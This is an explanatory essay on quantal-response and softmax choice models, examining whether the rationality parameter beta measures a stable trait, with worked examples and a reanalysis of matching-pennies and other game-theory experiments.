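# Quantal-response and Gibbs-distribution models of bounded rationality as measures of how strongly an agent favours better options

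## The logit choice rule and what its parameter means

Quantal-response and Gibbs-distribution models describe agents that choose better options more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. They are models of bounded rationality, which is decision-making that falls short of perfect maximisation because time, knowledge or computing power is limited. Economists, psychologists, physicists and machine-learning researchers use essentially the same formula under the names multinomial logit, softmax, Boltzmann rationality and the Gibbs distribution.

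*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea to the psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce, and to experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger. Their answers tracked the true difference in intensity, with some randomness when the difference was small. Economists later replaced intensities with payoffs. Daniel McFadden applied the formula to decisions such as how to commute, and game theorists used it to build the quantal response equilibrium, in which every player chooses noisily by payoff and correctly expects the others' choice probabilities. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls the formula "the default model of stochastic choice" in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from a numerical reward.

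The formula has one free parameter. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as the parameter goes to infinity the agent becomes a perfect maximiser. Many researchers read the values in between as a measure of how rational the agent is, or how hard it optimises. Franke and Degen, in *The softmax function*, list "optimality parameter" and "rationality parameter" among the parameter's names. Whether this reading is correct depends on what utility is and how one counts the options.

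### Utility has no natural unit

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. In the standard theory, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, these numbers are derived from choices between gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between a museum ticket for certain and a coin toss between a concert ticket and nothing. Then the utility of the museum ticket is halfway between the utilities of the concert ticket and nothing. Such choices determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, but not the zero point or the unit. Adding any constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by any positive number, gives another description of the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zero points and units.

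The choice of utility scale doesn't affect what a maximiser does, because the best option is the same on every scale. But if an agent merely favours better options, how often it takes the second-best option presumably depends on how much worse that option is, and measuring the difference requires a unit.

### The rule

Under the logit choice rule, or softmax, the agent picks option $x$ with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility $u(x)$ times the rationality parameter $\beta$:

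$$P(x) = \frac{e^{\beta u(x)}}{\sum_y e^{\beta u(y)}}$$

Game theorists usually write $\lambda$ for $\beta$, or $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the level of noise.

Suppose an agent chooses among three options worth 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$ the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. At $\beta = 3$ the probabilities are about 0.002, 0.05 and 0.95. At $\beta = 0$ every exponential equals 1, so each option has probability 1/3.

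Dividing one option's probability by another's makes the sum cancel:

$$\frac{P(x)}{P(y)} = e^{\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))}$$

Under the logit rule, an option that is one unit better than another is $e^\beta$ times as likely to be chosen, which is 2.7 times at $\beta = 1$ and 20 times at $\beta = 3$. Franke and Degen work through the case of $\beta = 5$, where the better option is about 150 times as likely to be chosen. They point out that whether this ratio should be considered large or small depends on whether one unit is a large difference in the application.

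The odds depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Options worth 10, 11 and 12 are chosen with the same probabilities as options worth 0, 1 and 2. The simplest rule that favours better options, which makes each probability proportional to the payoff, lacks this property. Goeree and colleagues observe that its probabilities change when a constant is added to the payoffs, and that it breaks down when payoffs are negative. With payoffs of 1 and 2, the better option is chosen two thirds of the time under this rule. Adding 10 to both payoffs reduces that share to 12/23, barely more than half.

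Doubling all the utilities has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. For example, options worth 0, 2 and 4 at $\beta = 1$ have probabilities of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, exactly the same as options worth 0, 1 and 2 at $\beta = 2$. So $\beta$ has units of one over utility, and its value can't be interpreted without knowing the unit of utility. If utility is money, an agent with a $\beta$ of 2 per pound is the same as one with a $\beta$ of 0.02 per penny.

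When the analyst has to estimate $\beta$ and infer the utilities from the same choices, the data identify only the product of $\beta$ and utility, and Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* that people commonly set $\beta$ to 1. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Axiomatic Tests for the Boltzmann Distribution*, prove a general version of this result. Unless utility is constant, the choice probabilities determine utility and the noise level, except that both can be multiplied by the same positive number and a constant can be added to utility.

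One remedy is to fix the scale by convention. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies a parameter of this kind to language models, sets the zero and the unit so that utilities span exactly one unit. On such a scale the three options have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1, and the agent that had $\beta = 1$ now has $\beta = 2$. This makes the parameter well defined, but its value then depends on which options mark the two ends of the scale. If those are the worst and best options on the menu, adding a fourth option worth 20 on the original scale shrinks the first three utilities to 0, 0.05 and 0.1, and $\beta$ rises to 20 even though the agent has not changed.

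### Luce's axiom

Many rules favour better options. One reason for choosing the exponential rule goes back to Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior* and its axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

Pitis contrasts the logit rule with a common alternative, "epsilon-greedy" choice, which violates the axiom. Suppose an agent takes the best option nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random from the whole menu. Between options worth 0 and 1, it chooses the better one with odds of 19 to 1. If an option worth 2 is added, the agent nearly always takes it and chooses the other two only when picking at random, so equally often. The odds between those two fall from 19 to 1 to even, though their values haven't changed. Under the logit rule at $\beta = 3$, the odds are about 20 to 1 both before and after the third option is added.

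Luce proved that if choice probabilities obey the axiom, each option $x$ can be assigned a positive number $v(x)$ such that the agent picks $x$ with probability $v(x) / \sum_y v(y)$. Setting $u = \log v$ gives the logit rule with $\beta = 1$. But this utility only redescribes the choices. It cannot show whether an agent chooses well or badly, because whichever option the agent picks most often automatically has the highest utility.

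To get the logit rule for utilities that come from somewhere else, one needs a stronger assumption, which Pitis adopts: the odds depend only on the difference in utility. Write $\psi(d)$ for the odds in favour of an option that is better by $d$. Given three options $a$, $b$ and $c$, the odds of $a$ over $c$ equal the odds of $a$ over $b$ times the odds of $b$ over $c$. Therefore

$$\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$$

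and the only increasing functions with this property are the exponentials, $\psi(d) = e^{\beta d}$ with $\beta > 0$. The argument needs at least three options. With two, there is no chain of odds to multiply, and many other curves do equally well.

The equation leaves the constant $\beta$ undetermined. The axioms establish that such a number exists for an agent whose choices obey them on a given utility scale, but not that it is a trait of the agent or that it would be the same a week later with higher stakes.

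### Maximising with noise

The second origin of the logit rule is an agent that adds a random error to the utility of every option each time it chooses, then takes the option with the highest total rather than the highest utility. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the choice frequencies follow the logit rule exactly.

The shortest proof is one by Holman and Marley, which Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, reproduces. A Gumbel error is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time, the kind of random time that passes before a radioactive atom decays, divided here by $\beta$. Write the waiting time for option $x$ as $Y_x$. The agent picks the option with the largest

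$$u(x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log Y_x$$

which is the option with the smallest $Y_x e^{-\beta u(x)}$. So the choice is a race between alarm clocks, in which the clock for option $x$ rings at an average rate of $e^{\beta u(x)}$. The chance that a given clock rings first is its share of the total rate, and that share is the logit formula.

In this derivation, $1/\beta$ measures the size of the errors, whose standard deviation is about $1.28/\beta$ in units of utility. In the three-option example, a typical error is larger than the gap between neighbouring options at $\beta = 1$ and less than half the gap at $\beta = 3$.

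McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reports that the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent, identically distributed errors that yields Luce's formula. (McFadden calls it "Weibull", a name now used for a related distribution.) Yellott adds that some other distributions also yield the formula for choices between two options, but only the Gumbel does once choices among three are included. Yellott also recalls that Luce had compared the formula's predictions with those from the normally distributed noise that Thurstone assumed in 1927, and found them virtually identical for two options. Experiments with two options are therefore close to useless for checking that the curve is exponential.

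A bigger problem with reading $\beta$ as "rationality" is that the noise may not come from mistakes. McFadden points out that a single person who draws fresh utilities for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different tastes, each choosing once. Everyone in that population maximises perfectly, so each person's own $\beta$ is infinite. An analyst who fits the logit rule to their pooled choices still gets a finite $\beta$, which measures how much tastes vary. According to Goeree and colleagues, economists more often attribute the noise to such unobserved variables than to bounded rationality. A low $\beta$ is evidence of poor choosing only if the analyst can rule out this explanation, for instance by observing the same person choose differently from the same options.

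Other derivations lead to the same formula, including one that assumes a penalty for processing information. Franke and Degen give a derivation that assumes nothing about the agent's mind. Suppose an analyst knows only the utilities and the average utility that an agent achieves. Among all the choice probabilities with that average, the logit rule gives the ones with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out and least predictable. For options worth 0, 0.5 and 1 and an average of 0.75, the probabilities 0.15, 0.20 and 0.65 would fit, but the logit probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62 are more spread out. Here $\beta$ is the number that makes the rule's average utility match the agent's. It summarises how well the agent performed, and many different mechanisms could have produced that result.

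### Duplicated options and the default distribution

Luce's axiom has a famous counterexample. A commuter who finds a car and a bus equally good takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses red and half blue. If the car, the red bus and the blue bus are treated as three options of equal utility, the logit rule gives each a probability of one third. The car's predicted share falls from a half to a third, even though only the colour of the buses has changed.

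The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in 1960, and McFadden illustrates it with two bicycles and a pony. Someone who likes bicycles and ponies equally and does not care about a bicycle's colour should pick the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. The logit rule instead gives each option a third whatever $\beta$ is, because their utilities are equal. Pitis defends the axiom only for independent actions and concedes that it fails for similar or redundant ones. Transport economists modify the rule by grouping similar options. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, the choice between the red and blue buses has its own scale parameter, and the car's share ranges from a third to a half depending on the ratio of that parameter to the one for the choice between car and bus.

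Duplicates matter even when the options are not equally good. If the worst option in the three-option example is listed ten times, for instance because there are ten indistinguishable ways of doing the worthless thing, the chance of picking the best option at $\beta = 1$ drops from 0.67 to 0.37. The agent looks much less competent, although its $\beta$ and utilities are unchanged.

What does the damage is the change in proportions, and the sheer number of options is innocent. Yellott imagines a person choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among $k$ identical copies of each. Under Luce's axiom the chance of ending up with coffee is the same for every $k$. So a list of options carries a hidden assumption about how often each kind of option would come up if the agent paid no attention to utility. It is better to state the assumption openly. The default distribution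 $q$ is how options or outcomes would be distributed with no optimisation at all. Reweighting it by exponentiated utility gives the Gibbs distribution:

$$p(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{\beta u(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_x q(x)\,e^{\beta u(x)}$$

The normalising term $Z(\beta)$, known in physics as the partition function, is the average of $e^{\beta u}$ under the default distribution $q$. It is always finite when there are finitely many options, but it can be infinite otherwise, in which case no Gibbs distribution exists. When $q$ is uniform, $q$ cancels and leaves the logit rule. For the commuter, a default of one half for the car and one quarter for each colour of bus restores the sensible answer. The formula does not supply that default, so someone has to decide that colour is irrelevant.

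When the default and the utilities are fixed, $\beta$ behaves as a measure of optimisation should, because average utility rises strictly with $\beta$. *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) proves this by showing that the slope of $\ln Z(\beta)$ is the average utility, and that the slope of that average is the variance of utility under the agent's own choices. This variance is positive unless all the options are equally good.

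### How far choices depart from the default

One can also ask how far an agent's choices have moved from the default, without mentioning utility. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), the average log-ratio of one distribution to another:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the agent follows the default. When the default is uniform over $n$ options, the divergence is at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which it reaches if the agent always picks the same option.

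At $\beta = 1$ in the three-option example, the worst option contributes −0.17 bits, the middle one −0.11 and the best one 0.66, for a total of about 0.38 bits.

| β | Probabilities of options worth 0, 1 and 2 | Average utility | Divergence from uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.38 bits |
| 3 | 0.002, 0.05, 0.95 | 1.95 | 1.3 bits |
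| infinite | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.58 bits |

Unlike $\beta$, the divergence does not depend on the units of utility, because doubling the utilities and halving $\beta$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. It still depends on the default distribution. If a commuter rides a bus two times in three, the divergence can be zero against a default of one third each for car, red bus and blue bus, but it is 0.08 bits against a default of half car and half bus.

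The set of options also affects $\beta$, even when the unit and the default are fixed. Franke and Degen compare two choosers, Alex, whose three options are worth 0, 1 and 1, and Bo, whose options are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Both average 0.75, which takes a $\beta$ of about 0.41 for Alex and 1.67 for Bo. Part of the gap arises because Alex's options are easier, with random choice averaging 0.67 against Bo's 0.5. But the values still differ if each chooser gets exactly halfway from random to perfect performance, which takes a $\beta$ of about 0.92 for Alex and 1.67 for Bo.

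Those two numbers don't mean that Bo is nearly twice as rational as Alex, but people make the same kind of comparison when they estimate $\beta$ for one player, model or task and compare it with the estimate for another. Such a comparison is meaningful only if an agent's $\beta$ stays the same when the stakes and the available options change. It may instead describe the agent only in combination with one utility scale and one set of options.

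## Matching-pennies experiments and whether the parameter carries over between payoffs

If $\beta$ is a property of the person choosing, it should stay the same when the payoffs change. Laboratory games are a good test of this because the experimenter sets the payoffs in money and can multiply them. The test is complicated, however, because how good an option is depends on what the other player does, and that player also chooses noisily.

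### An equilibrium of noisy players

In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) define the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a fixed point in which each player responds noisily to how they expect the others to play, and those expectations match the resulting choice probabilities.

In this game, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists Row's payoff first, then Column's.

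| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wins if the choices match (Up with Left, or Down with Right), and Column wins otherwise. With X = 1 this is the children's game of matching pennies. Write $p_U$ for the probability that Row chooses Up and $p_R$ for the probability that Column chooses Right. The expected payoffs are then $X(1-p_R)$ for Up, $p_R$ for Down, $p_U$ for Right and $1-p_U$ for Left. With two options, the logit rule turns the difference between their expected payoffs into a probability:

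$$p_U = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[X(1-p_R)\,-\,p_R]}}, \qquad p_R = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[2p_U-1]}}$$

Each probability appears in the other's equation, so one has to solve the two equations together, usually by computer. For X = 9 and $\beta = 1$, the solution is $p_U = 0.89$ and $p_R = 0.69$. If Column picks Left 31% of the time, Up is worth about 2.8 to Row and Down about 0.7, and this difference of 2.1 makes Row choose Up 89% of the time. Right is then worth 0.89 to Column and Left 0.11, so Column chooses Right 69% of the time, which matches the 31% assumed for Left.

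At $\beta = 0$ the payoffs have no effect and every option has probability one half. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing their own. McKelvey and Palfrey show that the logit version selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game, even when there are several. Matching pennies has only one. Both players must randomise in it, because if both choices were certain, the loser would want to switch. Players are willing to randomise only if their two options are equally good. The logit solution approaches this equilibrium because the payoff differences shrink as $\beta$ grows. With X = 9, Column's advantage from choosing Right approaches zero, but $\beta$ times that advantage approaches about 2.2, the value at which Column chooses Right 90% of the time.

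### Why Row's own payoff matters

Nash equilibrium oddly predicts that if X rises from 1 to 9, making Up much more attractive, Row's behaviour will not change. This is because Column is willing to randomise only if Row chooses Up exactly half the time, whatever the value of X. Column's behaviour should change, because Row is now indifferent only when $9(1-p_R) = p_R$, so Column chooses Right 90% of the time instead of 50%.

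Under QRE with $\beta > 0$, Row can't choose Up exactly half the time when X = 9. Column chooses Right more than half the time only if Right has the higher expected payoff, which requires Row to choose Up more than half the time. If Row chose Up exactly half the time, Column would choose Left half the time too. Up would then be worth 4.5 to Row and Down only 0.5, so Row would choose Up more often than Down. At $\beta = 1$, Row chooses Up 50% of the time when X = 1, 72% when X = 4 and 89% when X = 9.

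In 1995, the economist Jack Ochs published an experiment using these three values of X. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) describes the design and reanalyses the data. Sixteen people played each game for 56 to 64 rounds, with a new random opponent each round. Row players chose Up more often when X was larger, as QRE predicts and Nash equilibrium does not. But the logit model with its best-fitting noise level ($\mu = 0.66$, or a $\beta$ of about 1.5) predicts a larger effect than Ochs found, as if the players valued the big payoff at less than its full size.

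Games also complicate the idea that a higher $\beta$ means better performance. The solutions for X = 9 are:

| β (same for both players) | Row chooses Up | Column chooses Right | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| infinite | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Row earns the most when both players have a fairly low $\beta$, and earns less when both are perfectly rational than when both choose by tossing a coin. A higher $\beta$ would always help Row if Column's behaviour were fixed, but here it also makes Column better at avoiding Left. Row's frequency of Up first rises with $\beta$ and then falls, so that frequency alone isn't enough to determine $\beta$. For example, Row chooses Up 70% of the time both at $\beta = 5$ and at some value below 0.5.

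### Quadrupling the payoffs

In a 2000 paper in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber directly tested whether the size of payoffs matters. In each of eight sessions, 12 students played two of four games, for 50 rounds each. Game A was the game above with X = 9 and a unit of ten cents, so Row won 90 cents for Up and Left and all other wins paid 10 cents. Game B quadrupled Column's payoffs, and Game C quadrupled both players'. Game D was the same as Game A but cut Row's large payoff from 90 cents to 40.

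In Nash equilibrium, Row chooses Up half the time in all four games, and Column chooses Right 90% of the time in A, B and C and 80% in D. The observed frequencies in the table are averages of the session results that Goeree and colleagues list. The predictions come from solving the two logit equations at the fitted $\beta$, with payoffs in units of ten cents.

| Game | Fitted β | Up, observed | Up, predicted | Right, observed | Right, predicted |
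|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.38 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| B (Column's payoffs × 4) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| C (all payoffs × 4) | 1.97 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| D (large payoff cut to 40 cents) | 7.33 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

If $\beta$ stayed fixed, quadrupling all the payoffs would have the same effect as quadrupling $\beta$, and play should move towards the Nash equilibrium. With $\beta$ held at 5.38, the frequency of Up should fall from 0.69 in game A to 0.55 in game C. The observed frequency fell by much less, from 0.64 to 0.59. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested four predictions about payoff magnitude, and none of the four effects was statistically significant. Magnitude could still have an effect, because each game had only two to six sessions, and sessions of the same game differed by up to 18 percentage points in how often Row players chose Up.

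The fitted $\beta$, measured per ten cents, fell by a factor of about 2.7 from A to C. If $\beta$ were a fixed trait of the players, it would not have changed. If people judged payoffs only relative to the size of the stakes, it would have fallen by a factor of four, exactly cancelling the change in payoffs. The result is closer to the second prediction.

I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 2.7, though.

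From game A to game B, $\beta$ fell sevenfold, although only Column's payoffs had changed and neither player's behaviour moved by more than two percentage points. This happened because no single $\beta$ fits either game well. In game A, a logit equilibrium with Up at 0.64 has Right at either 0.51 or 0.89, but the students played Right with frequency 0.77. The fitted $\beta$ balances two errors, and small changes in the data can change it greatly. Solving each player's equation separately at the observed frequencies of game A gives a $\beta$ of about 0.46 for Row and 4.3 for Column. In game C the values are 0.06 and 1.4, an almost eightfold fall for Row and a threefold fall for Column.

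McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber also tried a "noisy Nash" model, in which players follow the Nash equilibrium some of the time and otherwise choose at random. It fitted better than logit QRE in three of the four games. Judging by the averages above, the exception is game B. This is awkward for QRE, because noisy Nash fitted better even though it always predicts that Row chooses Up half the time and so can't produce the own-payoff effect. Its advantage comes from predicting Column's choices more accurately.

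QRE fit better when players could differ in $\beta$. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) describes this version as one in which each player has their own $\beta$ and believes that everyone else shares it.

### Risk aversion and the noise that is left

A ninefold gap in $\beta$ between Row and Column players is hard to attribute to a difference in rationality. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues argue for giving both roles the same $\beta$ because experimenters assign the roles at random. The more likely cause of the gap is the assumption that 90 cents is worth nine times as much to a player as 10 cents.

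In a 2002 paper, Goeree and colleagues designed a game to separate noise from risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a safe payoff to a gamble with the same average. Each player chose between a safe option, which paid 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, which paid 10 or 370.

| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Up (safe) | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Down (risky) | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In the Nash equilibrium for players who care only about average money, Row chooses Up 53% of the time and Column chooses Right 53% of the time. However noisy the choices are, Column can't choose Right less than half the time if both players are more likely to choose better options than worse ones. If Column did, Down would pay Row more than Up on average, so Row would choose Down more than half the time. Right would then pay Column more than Left, so Column would choose Right more than half the time,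 a contradiction.

In six sessions of 10 to 12 people, Column players chose Right only 35% of the time, and Left was the more common choice in every session. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a utility function that flattens as payoffs grow, $u(x) = x^{1-r}$. At $r = 0$ utility equals the money received, and at $r = 0.5$ it is the square root of that amount. They estimated $r$ and the noise level $\mu$ together for three sets of experiments. The last column of the table gives $\beta = 1/\mu$.

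| Experiment | Risk aversion r | Noise μ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs's three games | 0.42 | 0.010 | 100 |
| Safe and risky options | 0.44 | 0.150 | 6.7 |
| Games A to D | 0.43 | 0.042 | 24 |

Risk aversion was almost identical across the three, while the noise level varied fifteenfold. If either parameter is a trait that people carry from game to game, it is risk aversion, $r$. Independent evidence supports this reading. The people who played the game with safe and risky options also made ten choices between simple lotteries, which gave a similar, though somewhat lower, $r$ of 0.31.

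Ochs, however, had paid in lottery tickets for a cash prize, which in theory removes any effect of risk aversion, because twice as many tickets means exactly twice the chance of winning. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the procedure failed, but their risk-aversion parameter might also reflect something other than an aversion to monetary risk. When they assumed instead that players misjudge probabilities, the model fitted Ochs's data about equally well, but only if people underweight small probabilities, whereas other experiments suggest that people overweight them.

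Risk aversion explains much of what went wrong in games A to D. With $r = 0.43$, 90 cents is worth only about 3.5 times as much as 10 cents. Row is then indifferent when Column chooses Right 78% of the time, close to the 77% observed in game A. But risk aversion alone would still leave Row choosing Up half the time, so the model also needs noise to explain the observed 64%. Risk aversion also reduces the effect of larger stakes, because quadrupling every payoff multiplies these utilities by only 2.2. Even if the players' true $\beta$ had stayed the same, an analyst who treats money as utility would see it fall by a factor of 1.8, which is a good part of the observed 2.7.

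The noise levels in the table are harder to explain. Goeree and colleagues suspect they vary because payoff scales, subjects and procedures differed. Some sessions were computerised and others were run by hand, and Ochs's subjects chose a mix of the two options rather than a single one. They also point out that the estimate depends on the unit of payoff, and that it's unclear how to put lottery tickets and cash on a common scale. Some of the fifteenfold variation may therefore come from the units. The estimate also depends on the assumed utility function. Ochs's data gave a noise level of 0.66 when utility was equal to the payoff and 0.010 with risk aversion, though part of that difference also comes from the change of scale.

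### One parameter for many games

Rogers and colleagues avoided most of these differences in scale. They had 74 students at two Californian universities play 17 games once each, with payoffs that were nearly all two-digit numbers of points. When they fitted $\beta$ separately to each game, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.98, except in two games where the best fit was infinite, which corresponds to Nash equilibrium. The best common value was 0.10, but they rejected the hypothesis that one value holds for all the games.

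$\beta$ carries over badly between games, but less badly than the parameter of the main rival theory, the cognitive hierarchy model, which assumes that people reason a limited number of steps ahead and then choose the best option. Fit is measured by how much of the log-likelihood gap between assuming random choice and knowing the actual choice frequencies a model closes. The quantal-response model closes 71% of this gap with a separate $\beta$ for each game and half of it with one common value. The cognitive hierarchy model closes 82% with separate values but only 33% with a common one.

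Some of the variation reflects how the experimenters listed the options. One of the 17 games was a matching-pennies game in which Row's option Down appeared twice. The best-fitting logit model predicted that Row would choose one of the two copies 48% of the time, but actual players did so 22% of the time. This is the red bus/blue bus problem again, and no value of $\beta$ fixes it, because a lower $\beta$ favours the copies and a higher one makes Column more likely to choose the better reply.

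Rogers and colleagues also tested whether $\beta$ differs between players. They could not reject the hypothesis that all players share one $\beta$ within any single game. They could reject it when they pooled the games, but allowing $\beta$ to differ between players raised the share of the gap closed only from 50% to 53%. The share rose to 60% in a model where players also underestimate each other, each believing that nobody's $\beta$ exceeds a limit that depends on their own. In these data, differences between players matter less than differences between games.

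However, Goeree and colleagues successfully apply a $\beta$ of 0.4 to two experiments by Russell Cooper and coauthors. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns a player more, the model predicts that 22% of choices are cooperative, and the observed rate was 20 to 25%. In a "battle of the sexes", where two players must choose differently to earn anything, it predicts that about 40% choose the less favourable option. The observed rate was 37%, and the symmetric Nash equilibrium predicts 25%.

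A pricing experiment by Monica Capra and coauthors is a more demanding case. Two sellers chose prices between 60 and 160, and the more expensive seller lost some sales. Since each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 60, however small the loss of sales. When the loss was small, the average price was 121. A logit model with a $\beta$ estimated from a different experiment predicted 128. Noise has a large effect here because each seller's high prices make it worthwhile for the other to charge more.

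Goeree and colleagues nonetheless warn that there is no reason in principle to expect a $\beta$ from one experiment to work in another with different subjects and payment rules. It has carried over in some cases where the subjects and stakes were similar.

### Can noise explain anything?

A model with adjustable noise may fit well simply because it could fit any data. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that QRE in its general form is this flexible. For any finite game, and any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, some noise with an average of zero makes that behaviour a QRE. This holds even if the noise must be independent across options, or must have the same distribution for every option. The model rules out some behaviour only when both requirements apply.

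*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a simple construction that makes an agent choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 2 90% of the time. The better option has no noise. The noise on the worse option adds 2 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 18 with probability 0.1. This noise averages zero, but 90% of the time it makes the worse option appear to be worth 3, so the agent chooses it.

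The construction with identical distributions uses a dial marked from 0 to 20. The noise on the better option is the reading from one spin, and the noise on the worse option is that reading plus 2, starting again from 0 after 20. Each noise term on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere on the dial, so the two have the same distribution. But unless the spin lands in the last tenth of the dial, the worse option gets 2 more than the better one, which outweighs its disadvantage of 1.

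The same approach works for each player in a game, because the other players' behaviour fixes that player's expected payoffs. So if the noise is unrestricted, a perfect fit in a single game is no evidence for QRE, however many rounds people play. Haile and colleagues add that one could not infer anything about the players' payoffs from their behaviour in such a game.

Goeree and colleagues replied by restricting the response rule instead of the noise. In a *regular* QRE, every option has a positive probability of being chosen, these probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, raising an option's expected payoff makes it more likely to be chosen, and better options are chosen more often than worse ones. The last condition is the crucial one, and it is guaranteed when the noise is independent and identically distributed across options, as in the logit model.

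These conditions are enough to derive the own-payoff effect without assuming a particular formula. Suppose X rises but Row does not choose Up more often. Column then has no additional reason to choose Right, so Column still chooses Left at least as often, and Row wins a larger prize for matching it. This makes Up better than before, so Row must choose it more often, which contradicts the assumption. The conditions also limit behaviour within a single game. In a version with X = 9 where the loser pays 1 instead of getting nothing, only a sixth of the possible combinations of choice frequencies are consistent with a regular QRE.

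The strength of this reply depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a regular QRE allows any rate of cooperation below one half. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three options per player where the logit model gives one option almost no probability over a wide range of $\beta$, and the other two can split the rest in nearly any proportion as long as the better one gets at least half. A good fit in such games is weak evidence for the model. Even in asymmetric matching pennies, a model with a separate $\beta$ for each player can match every point in the permitted region. A single $\beta$ for both players narrows the region to a curve, which is why the logit model could fail so clearly in games A to D.

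The results of the game with safe and risky options contradict every regular QRE in which utility equals the money payoff, so real behaviour can violate the model's restrictions. Goeree and colleagues responded by changing the utility function, which was reasonable given the lottery choices. But such an experiment then tests the assumptions about noise and utility together.

Both sides agree that comparisons between games are more informative, but these require an assumption about how noise changes between games. The simplest, which Haile and colleagues call invariance, is that it doesn't change. In the logit model, this means that $\beta$ carries over. Haile and colleagues report that studies typically estimate a new value for each treatment, which leaves invariance untested, although Goeree and colleagues wrote in 2018 that using one model for all treatments is the norm. Of the studies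 that tested a fixed distribution, Haile and colleagues cite one success, in a bargaining-like game called the traveller's dilemma, and rejections in auctions and across a varied set of games.

They also propose a test that does not require noise to stay the same when payoffs change. The test removes one of a player's options in a game where this leaves the expected payoffs of the remaining options unchanged. If the noise on those options is also unchanged, none of them should become less likely to be chosen. The test can refute noisy maximisation without assuming a logit curve or a constant $\beta$.

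### The shape of the noise

What $\beta$ measures depends on the shape of the noise distribution, which can vary even when the noise is independent and identically distributed. In the logit model, each extra unit of payoff difference multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by the same factor. In the probit model, where the noise is normally distributed, this factor grows with the payoff difference, so large mistakes are much rarer. If the difference in noise between the options is uniformly distributed, the probability of choosing the better option rises linearly with the payoff difference until it reaches 1, and beyond that point the agent never makes a mistake.

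Logit and probit curves that agree on small payoff differences can disagree badly on large ones. A logit chooser with $\beta = 1$ picks the better of two options 73% of the time when it is better by one unit. If a probit chooser is adjusted to match that rate, then at a difference of three units the logit chooser picks the better option 95% of the time and the probit chooser 97%. At six units, the logit chooser makes a mistake about once in 400 choices and the probit chooser about once in 9,000. If the probit model is the true one, an analyst who fits a logit curve will find a higher $\beta$ in experiments with large payoff differences than in those with small ones, even though the person's choice rule is the same in both.

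Noise can also grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues remark that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. If the noise multiplies payoffs instead of adding to them, and has a suitable distribution, choices follow the power rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its payoff raised to the power $\beta$. The odds between two options then depend on the ratio of their payoffs. With $\beta = 2$, an option that pays twice as much as another is four times as likely to be chosen, whether the choice is between 10 and 20 cents or 10 and 20 dollars.

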